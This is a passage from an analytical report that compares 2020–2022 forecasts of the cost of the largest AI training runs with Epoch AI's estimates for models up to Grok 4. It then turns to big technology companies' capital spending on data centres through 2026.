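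| Forecast | End of 2024 | Doubling time, 2024–2050 | Implied cost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, low | $10 million | 11.2 years | about $50 million |
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million | 8.4 years | about $300 million |
| Superforecasters, high | $70 million | 6.7 years | about $1 billion |
| Experts, median | $60 million | 3.9 years (high) to 12.5 years (low) | |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion (2025) | 2.5 years from 2025, until the ceiling | about $535 billion |

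The superforecasters' 2050 amounts are calculated from the other two columns. At 8.4 years per doubling, spending doubles 3.1 times in 26 years, so $35 million grows to about $300 million. Cotra's projection for 2050 is about 1,800 times higher. The superforecasters' high estimate for 2050 matches what she expected for 2025.

Each participant gave an amount that they thought spending had only a 5% chance of exceeding. The $70 million in the high row is the median of those amounts, so about half of the superforecasters named a higher one. The low and high rows do not show the most extreme forecasts.

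The forecast growth in spending slows only after 2024. Several forecasters thought the largest runs of 2022 cost about $10 million, and reaching $35 million by the end of 2024 would take a doubling every 15 or 16 months. That is close to the trend for the largest models. If compute doubles every ten months, as Sevilla and colleagues had estimated, and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, spending doubles about every 15 months. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the end of 2030. The institute classed any forecast below $110 million for 2030 as low. If the typical forecast was near $110 million, the superforecasters expected spending to double every three or four years from 2024 to 2030 and only about every 14 years after that.

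### Why the teams expected so little

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes many of the summaries. One team explained that its members with low estimates had multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Those with high estimates had followed Cotra and assumed rapid growth up to a limit set by company budgets or a share of GDP.

The low estimates relied heavily on the claim that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years. One team put AlphaZero, from 2017, and PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, in the same price range. The published dollar estimates looked flat or even falling after AlphaGo Zero, but the AlphaGo Zero figure used public rental prices. A $10 million run was an increase over Carey's lower figure of about $3 million, and over GPT-3. The compute data that Sevilla and colleagues had published before the tournament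 also pointed to rising costs, though only tentatively.

Another team compared GPT-3's $4.6 million cost with the $200 million to $1.5 billion that OpenAI's 2018 trend implied for a run in 2021. The team also cited Carey's argument that the trend would soon exceed the budgets of the biggest companies. The trend had broken, but companies could still afford slower growth. For example, if spending had doubled every year from $10 million in mid-2022, the largest run would have cost $57 million by the end of 2024.

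A third argument was that "the days of 'easy money' may be over", since Meta and Google were cutting costs. The downturn was a fair reason to doubt that anyone would soon spend $1 billion on a training run, but it had less bearing on whether a run would cost $35 million or $100 million. A company can cut its total budget and still spend more on one small item, and even $100 million was about 0.4% of the $26 billion that Google spent on research and development each year when Cotra wrote her report.

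### Scarce data after Chinchilla

The best technical argument for low spending came from a DeepMind paper published in March 2022. DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a model's size and its training data, and found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they were trained on. To demonstrate this, it trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed one four times its size.

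One team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would lack enough data for optimal training, so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. A rough calculation supports the concern. An essay that another team cited, by the blogger nostalgebraist, estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text were available. Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. The largest model that could follow the same recipe would then have 160 billion parameters and need:

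> 6 × (1.6 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (3.2 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run limited to about 3×10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $30 million at Cotra's 2020 estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A forecast of $35 million for 2024 was therefore defensible for anyone who took this limit as firm.

The limit was soft, however, because a developer who runs short of text can still improve a model by making it larger than the recipe recommends, though this uses compute less efficiently. The text estimate also left out sources such as private messages and transcripts of audio and video. The team that cited the essay doubted that the shortage would last, because other kinds of data, such as video, could keep growing. Smaller models also do not necessarily take less compute to train. Chinchilla took as much as the larger model it outperformed, because DeepMind trained it on four times as much data.

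### Cheaper training and larger budgets

Several forecasters thought that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models would hold spending down. One team expected these savings to make costs level off after 2030 and possibly fall.

This confuses the cost of a fixed task with the budget for the largest experiment. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years and better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years, an equally capable model costs about $470,000 to train by the end of 2024. But question 46 was about the largest experiment, and a developer can use the savings to train something bigger, as several did between 2012 and 2018.

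Budgets can also fall while prices fall, as they did in Moravec's account of AI research between 1960 and 1990. The effect on spending depends on demand. If the price of compute halves and developers buy more than twice as much, they spend more. One team did address demand, suggesting that companies might have spent too little a few years earlier and were now reaching diminishing returns. On that view, cheaper hardware would mostly satisfy the desire for bigger models. This is a coherent reason to expect flat budgets, though in 2022 there was little evidence that larger models were no longer worth the expense.

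The superforecasters also expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years, too slowly to make up for such small budgets. With spending doubling every 8.4 years, the compute used in the largest run would double about every 2.8 years, compared with every ten months in the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. The superforecasters were therefore predicting a sharp slowdown in the growth of compute as well as spending.

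Two other arguments concerned the cost of a single run. Some forecasters thought developers would eventually train many small parts and combine them, so total spending could rise while each experiment stayed cheap. Others noted a general agreement that training for more than a few months was unwise, which limits a run to what one cluster can do in that time. At $1 per chip-hour, a three-month run needs about 16,000 chips if it costs $35 million and about 460,000 if it costs $1 billion. Needing that many chips was a serious obstacle in 2022.

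Forecasters who expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the revenue that better AI would bring. One allowed for astronomical budgets if AI caused explosive economic growth. Most superforecasters thought such growth very unlikely. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, was 3.75%. They therefore had little reason to accept Cotra's assumption that companies would soon see a chance to train a transformative model and would spend accordingly. Even so, $300 million in 2050 is low for ordinary commercial research, at just over 1% of the Google budget mentioned above.

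### Cotra's revision of August 2022

During the tournament, Cotra published a revised forecast of her own. The market downturn that had worried the teams made her think a $1 billion run by 2025 was "a little less likely". But she also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The two changes are compatible because a shortfall in the 2025 budget delays her forecast only slightly. If the largest run that year cost $300 million, her conservative figure, instead of $1 billion, spending would be 1.7 doublings lower. With spending and FLOP per dollar each doubling every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency doubling every three, effective compute would make up that difference in about a year and a half.

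She had also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar buys, for three reasons:

- Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, did two to three times as much work per dollar as the V100 she had used for her estimate.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price.
- Developers were now getting about half of a chip's peak speed during training, up from a third.

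Multiplying 2.5 by 2.5 by 1.5 gives a correction of a little over nine. A dollar in 2025 would then buy about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 4 × 10¹⁷, and a $300 million run would use nearly three times as much compute as the $1 billion run in her original forecast. Part of this gain comes only from including the discounts large companies get, so $1 billion represents a larger purchase in the 2022 estimate than in her 2020 forecast.

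Cotra gave more weight to changes in what the AI system would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could quickly develop AI that did the rest. A smaller model trained on shorter tasks might manage that. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

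The Chinchilla result led Cotra to expect that a transformative model would need a larger training run, although some tournament forecasters took the same paper as a reason to expect smaller runs. Her method set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then calculated how much training data it would need. In 2020 she had assumed that the data needed grew with the 0.8th power of model size, but DeepMind found that it grew in direct proportion. A model 1,000 times larger would therefore need 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times, and so four times as much compute as under her 2020 assumption.

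Cotra admitted that she had not thought very hard about her 2020 trendlines for spending, hardware and algorithms. She now expected profitable AI products to speed up progress in chips and algorithms by attracting more investment in research on both. She still put the chance of training transformative AI for less than $10 billion at only about 15%. She also told a reader that if it had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing that quickly. Her 2020 spending trendline had reached $100 billion by 2040, so this passing remark suggests a somewhat lower figure for the long run too.

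### The dispute over the tournament figures

When the comparison with Cotra's forecast appeared, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "honestly baffled how they could be so bad". He objected that even the most aggressive forecaster expected a run of only $70 million and thought it would take until around 2032 to double to $140 million. He misread the figure, because $70 million is the group's median upper estimate and many individuals went higher. His criticism still applies to the typical superforecaster, who saw only a 5% chance of spending above roughly $70 million.

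Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but "not ridiculous", since they dated from before ChatGPT, Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in early 2023, and any solid information about GPT-4. The timing is a good defence of the 2024 figure. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 at an amortised cost of about $40 million. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was therefore out of date almost as soon as they submitted it, but outsiders could not have known that.

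It is a weaker defence of the later figures. Kokotajlo answered that $140 million was only about a quarter of the roughly $500 million in computing that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. He was comparing the cost of one run with a sum that had to cover many. But even if the final run took only a tenth to a half of that sum, as in Cotra's estimate for whole projects, it would have cost $50 million to $250 million. Anyone who knew of the 2019 investment had reason to expect a run to cost more than $35 million by 2024, and far more than $300 million by 2050.

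Some of the error may have come from how the tournament worked. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on existential risk. On spending, though, the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. One commenter suspected groupthink, but limited effort is at least as likely an explanation. A participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, although another found the later stages better. On the related question about the price of compute, one team said that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices worse than those already available.

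The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. The results, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, do not include a score for the spending question, but they show that participants underestimated AI progress more generally. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, so their low AI forecasts did not come from general pessimism about new technology.

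Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. On spending, extrapolation would have helped little for 2024, because doubling every 15 months from $10 million gives almost the same figure as the superforecasters' median. It would have changed their 2030 forecasts much more.

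## 2022 to 2026: what the largest training runs cost

According to Epoch AI's cost series, the most expensive model published by the end of November 2022, a month after the tournament closed, cost about $5 million to train. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, at a cost of $40 million, but did not publish it until March 2023.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The table gives the main models in that series, with amortised costs in 2023 dollars for the final training run only. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from a separate list in which Epoch AI estimates compute but not cost.

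| Model | Published | Training compute, FLOP | Cost of the final run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | $4 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | $4 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ |
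| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

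The record cost of a training run barely rose between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022. OpenAI Five, a game-playing program, cost $4 million to train, and GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, cost $5 million, although it used almost 40 times as much compute. So the tournament teams that thought training costs had been flat for years were right about published models.

Two jumps then multiplied the record training cost by 100 in less than three years. The first was GPT-4. The second appears in the cost series as Grok 4, but it probably came five months earlier with Grok-3, which would have cost about $450 million if it got the same FLOP per dollar as Grok 4. Between the jumps, the record rose only from $40 million to $50 million. A growth rate measured over two or three years therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes a jump.

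From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold, cost about 250-fold and FLOP per dollar about 6.5-fold. Compute doubled nearly eleven times, and higher spending accounted for eight of those doublings. It grew 4.2-fold a year, close to the 4.4-fold that Epoch AI finds for notable models since 2010. That is a doubling every 5.8 months, while Sevilla and colleagues had estimated ten months for the largest models. If compute had doubled every ten months, a run in July 2025 would have used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 used. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise, and it did not last.

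In early December 2026 the series still ended with Grok 4. An Epoch AI overview also listed it as the largest known run that September, though parts of it were out of date. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the running record from Epoch AI's database. Its July 2026 edition puts the rise since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold, which suggests that no run in the database by then had cost much more than Grok 4.

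This series has no published estimate for any model released in 2026, but that is only weak evidence that no training run has cost more than Grok 4's. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times the cost of Grok 4's final run.

### How Epoch AI prices a run

Most of these figures come from the method that Cottier and colleagues published in 2024. They took 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they came out. For each one, the calculation has four steps:

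1. Estimate the chip-hours, meaning the number of chips times the hours each one ran. Developers rarely publish the length of a run, but chip-hours are often easier to work out.
2. Look up what the chips cost to buy, and add the rest of the server and the network.
3. Reduce that price for the time between the chip's release and the start of training, which gives the value of the hardware when the run begins.
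4. Charge the run for the value lost during training, and add electricity.

The third and fourth steps both use the 28% yearly loss of value:

> hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The factor of 0.32 approximates that loss as a straight line, which works well for runs that last a few months. On average, the accelerator chips account for 44% of the total, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%.

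Google doesn't sell its AI chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their price. They made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips, then took the geometric mean. For the TPU v4, the two estimates are about $2,200 and $12,100, and the mean is about $5,200. Using that mean helps explain why Gemini 1.0 Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4 despite using more than twice the compute. At $12,100 per chip, Gemini's estimated hardware cost would more than double.

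Across the 41 models, cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices give almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year (2.1 to 3.1). Excluding the models trained on Google's chips raises the rate to about threefold a year. Individual models lie far from the fitted line, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in costs on a logarithmic scale.

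Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of cost growth, 3.5-fold a year. This rate corresponds to a different measure of compute, the training compute of frontier language models, which has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If FLOP per dollar improves by 49% a year, as the same dashboard estimates for chips since 2023, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold. The record cost of a training run rose from $4 million when GPT-3 came out to $500 million with Grok 4, or about 2.6-fold a year, which is between the two published rates.

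Cottier and colleagues projected from GPT-4 that the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The low and high ends of their interval for the growth rate give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion for the same date. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the most expensive model in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million, so Grok 4 was well above the trend. If the record had kept growing at that rate from Grok 4, it would have passed $1 billion in spring 2026.

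The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an entry "Confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

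Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. It based this figure on what it knew about Grok-3's training and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up since then. Epoch AI acknowledges significant uncertainty because the estimate relies on a few public statements from xAI, which are often vague. The older estimate for Grok-3 is so close to the Grok 4 figure that xAI would have barely scaled up between the two models, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

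It then priced those hours in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million. Adding depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also gives $490 million. For earlier models, rental prices had produced estimates about twice as high as amortised costs did, but for Grok 4 the two agree. This makes the figure easier to compare with old forecasts, which mostly used rental prices. Both methods multiply the same uncertain number of hours, so their agreement doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

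### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's statements about its own models are consistent with these estimates. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis and now heads Anthropic, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". The company gave a similar figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. Epoch AI inferred from the second figure that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the figure isn't independent evidence for that compute estimate.

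Both models were among the best of their time, and neither seems to have cost much more than GPT-4. The best-performing models were no longer the most expensive to train. By Epoch AI's count, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

Amodei's forecasts were higher than his accounts of Anthropic's own spending. In April 2024 he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. Cottier and colleagues took the first figure to be an amortised cost. No known 2024 run cost that much, and Grok 4 cost about half as much a year later. Amodei, an insider forecasting a few months ahead, thus overshot by at least as much as Cotra, who made her forecast for 2025 more than four years in advance. Nobody has published evidence of a $10 billion run by 2026, though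 one may have taken place in secret.

The most widely quoted training cost from a developer is that of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3, the company put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

Readers who took $5.6 million as the price of developing the model therefore mistook the cost of the final training run for the cost of the whole project. The multiplier of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues use would put compute for the whole development at $7 million to $22 million, before salaries. If DeepSeek divided its spending as MiniMax and Z.ai did in the data that Denain and Wu collected, a final run of $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $45 million of research and development compute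 across the company. Both estimates are only illustrations, since neither ratio comes from DeepSeek. The appropriate comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is GPT-4's $40 million, or about $80 million at rental prices, rather than OpenAI's yearly bill.

### Why a run is getting harder to price

In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all the training that followed it. Then they began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the training after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

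Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the effect on budgets with round numbers. A developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Compute for later training was also growing quickly, by one estimate as much as tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months.

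Reinforcement learning complicates the conversion from FLOP to dollars because it uses chips inefficiently. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but 20% at most in reinforcement learning. If a run splits its FLOP equally between pretraining at 25% of peak speed and reinforcement learning at 10%, it needs 75% more chip-hours than a run that performs the same number of FLOP at 25% throughout, so it costs 75% more.

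Benchmark scores also can't be used to infer the training compute of reasoning models, because these models score higher partly by using more compute when they answer. Epoch AI therefore gives no training compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it thinks all three probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training runs have also been getting longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When a run takes several months and its dates are secret, outsiders have to guess how old the chips were at the start. In Cottier and colleagues' method, a one-year difference in chip age changes the estimated hardware cost by 28%.

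It is also hard to decide what counts as one run. Developers often build several models from the same pretrained base. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This avoids counting the base twice, but each new version adds to the cost attributed to it. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's cost should include a share of the larger one's. Amodei apparently had this in mind when he added that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

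These changes make a model's name a less reliable guide to its budget. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. At Grok 4's FLOP per dollar, that would cost about $1 billion. OpenAI instead used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but its cost series has no entry for it.

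### Forecast against outcome

The next table converts the forecasts to 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 18% between 2020 and 2023, so Cotra's $1 billion becomes $1.2 billion. The table gives actual training costs at rental prices, as Cotra's forecast did. It doubles the amortised costs of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B because Cottier and colleagues found that costs at rental prices were about twice as high on average. For Grok 4, the rental and amortised estimates agree.

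| Forecast | Date | Forecast cost of the largest run | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, as Lohn and Musser priced it | July 2025 | nearly $3 trillion | $500 million (Grok 4) | nearly 6,000 |
| Cotra, central | 2025 | $1.2 billion | $500 million (Grok 4) | 2.4 |
| Cotra, conservative | 2025 | $350 million | $500 million (Grok 4) | 0.7 |
| *What 2026 looks like* | 2023 | hundreds of millions of dollars | $80 million (GPT-4) | about 3 or more |
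| Tournament, experts' median | end of 2024 | $60–70 million | $100 million (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.6–0.7 |
| Tournament, superforecasters' median | end of 2024 | $35–40 million | $100 million (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.4 |

Lohn and Musser extended the 2018 trend only to show that it could not hold. By July 2025 it reaches about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The gap in dollars is larger because they held the price of compute constant, while Grok 4's compute cost roughly a fifth as much per FLOP as they assumed.

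The other forecasts are all within a factor of about three of the published outcomes, which is roughly the error Cottier and colleagues allow for a single estimate. This evidence is too uncertain to rank Cotra's central and conservative forecasts. The central forecast was closer if Grok 4 cost $800 million, and the conservative one was closer if it cost $400 million.

If spending starts at $2–8 million in mid-2020 and doubles every six months, her path puts the largest run at $64–256 million by the end of 2022. GPT-4, at about $80 million, is within that range. But developers seem to have missed two earlier thresholds she thought they would quite likely reach, a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. The most expensive models published by those dates cost about $8 million at rental prices. She was including unpublished runs, but no run of the size she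 expected by those dates has since become known. Developers seem to have reached the second threshold in 2022, with GPT-4.

The superforecasters' tournament forecast looks worse than the table suggests, because the question covered unreleased experiments. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had probably done much of the training for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. One Epoch AI list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that run, which would cost about $60 million at Grok 4's FLOP per dollar. The review *AI in 2025* gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly $390 million at the same rate. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 a little below Grok 4's, which fits the higher figure much better.

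Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million in total. GPT-4.5 was one of several, so its final run must have cost less than that if the estimate is right. At $200 million to $400 million, it would have cost five to eleven times the superforecasters' median and about three to six times their upper estimate of $70 million.

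The tournament forecast was also too low when converted to compute. Llama 3.1 405B's figures imply slightly more than 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024. At 7 × 10¹⁷, a $35 million run uses about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI used nearly that much for GPT-4 in 2022, before or during the tournament. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used twice the forecast amount and came out a year before the date in the question. Kokotajlo's forecast of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2024 equals the Gemini estimate, so his compute figure was more accurate than his price.

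### Did Cotra's errors cancel?

Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on spending $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast was close, even though GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP was near the record in 2020.

Epoch AI's cost estimate makes it possible to test each half of the product. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $490 million works out at 1.02 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Dividing Cotra's inputs by these figures gives:

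> ($1 billion ÷ $490 million) × (4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.02 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.04 × 0.39 ≈ 0.8

On the central estimates, Cotra's spending figure was about twice the actual cost and her FLOP per dollar was about two-fifths of the actual value, so the errors roughly cancel. Adjusting for inflation makes both errors slightly larger but doesn't change the product of the two figures, which is the training compute.

Hardware improved at the rate Cotra assumed, so the second error has other causes. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At $2 an hour and a third of peak speed, the fraction Cotra assumed, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is four times what she calculated for a V100 in 2020, which over five years matches her doubling time of two and a half years. Part of the error arose because her spreadsheet's figure for 2025 implies a starting value of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar instead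 of the 1.5 × 10¹⁷ that her V100 price gives. The rest arose because Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a much higher fraction of peak speed than a third.

That fraction is somewhat suspect. If 246 million H100-hours produced 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, well above the range that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining, and reinforcement learning should have lowered the fraction. It is more plausible if xAI did much of the training in a less precise 8-bit format, in which the chips are faster. Measured against Denain and Wu's peak speed for that format, the fraction is 37%.

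If the chips really ran at a third of their 16-bit peak, at least one of the Grok 4 estimates is wrong, and the test comes out differently depending on which:

- With the chip-hours right and the compute too high, the run used about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's FLOP per dollar was then only a third too low, her spending was still twice the outcome, and her compute forecast was about 40% too high.
- With the compute right and the chip-hours too low, the run took about 420 million hours and cost about $840 million. Her spending forecast was then within 20% of the outcome, and there was little error to cancel.

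The cancellation is the best interpretation of the published figures, but it is not certain. The compute forecast is more accurate than either of its parts, since it stays within a factor of two in all three cases.

Cotra's 2022 correction would have made the match worse. It raises the 2025 figure to about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost four times the value implied by Grok 4. At that rate, a $1 billion run would have used 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Even her conservative budget of $300 million would have bought 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice that estimate.

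## 2022 to 2026: capital spending and data centres

Grok 4's final training run cost about $500 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than four times that amount per day on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Epoch AI calculates that these four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

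Capital spending is a poor measure of what one training run costs, but it is better evidence of how much technology companies can spend on computing, which Carey and Cotra both had to guess.

### From $128 billion to more than $700 billion

| Capex, billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 25 | 19 | 23 | 128 |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 32 | 25 | 152 |
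| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 35 | 148 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 39 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 72 | 118 | 416 |
| 2026, planned | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The first three rows give cash payments from the companies' filings. The next two come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the 2024 company figures in them are calculated from its growth rates. The plans for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which collected them after the October earnings reports. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

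The definition of capex changes in 2024 because the Platformonomics figures include finance leases, under which a company takes delivery of equipment and pays for it over its useful life. The change matters most for Microsoft, whose 2025 capex is $83 billion in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* and $118 billion under the broader measure. The four companies together made about $230 billion in cash payments in 2024, so the new definition accounts for about a fifth of the apparent jump from 2023.

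Capex in 2022 showed little sign of the rapid growth that followed. The tournament team that thought easy money might be over was right for about a year, as Amazon and Meta cut their spending in 2023 and the four companies' total fell slightly. From the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, quarterly capex at the four companies and Oracle grew at 72% a year (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%), according to a trend fitted by Epoch AI.

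The companies plan to spend 73% to 78% more in 2026 than in 2025, and they have already spent most of the planned total. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion in the first nine months, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter, which was 84% more than a year earlier. To meet their plans, the companies would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter.

Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed delays in capacity that Microsoft had expected from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

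For 2027, only plans and forecasts are available. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless developers agree to slow down. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, after $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

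Some headline figures are even larger because they add up commitments for many years, which should not be counted as money spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not started. Meta has committed about $825 billion, according to RTTNews' *Meta Plans To Raise Up To $95 Bln To Fund AI Expansion* (2026).

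Few of the older forecasters imagined spending this high, even as an upper limit. Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds $20 billion every five weeks, and $20 billion was Carey's ceiling for what a company could spend on one experiment. The four companies may spend $1 trillion in 2027, as much as OpenAI's 2018 figure for the world's yearly spending on computer hardware, though part of the companies' spending will go on land and buildings.

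### How much of the money is for AI

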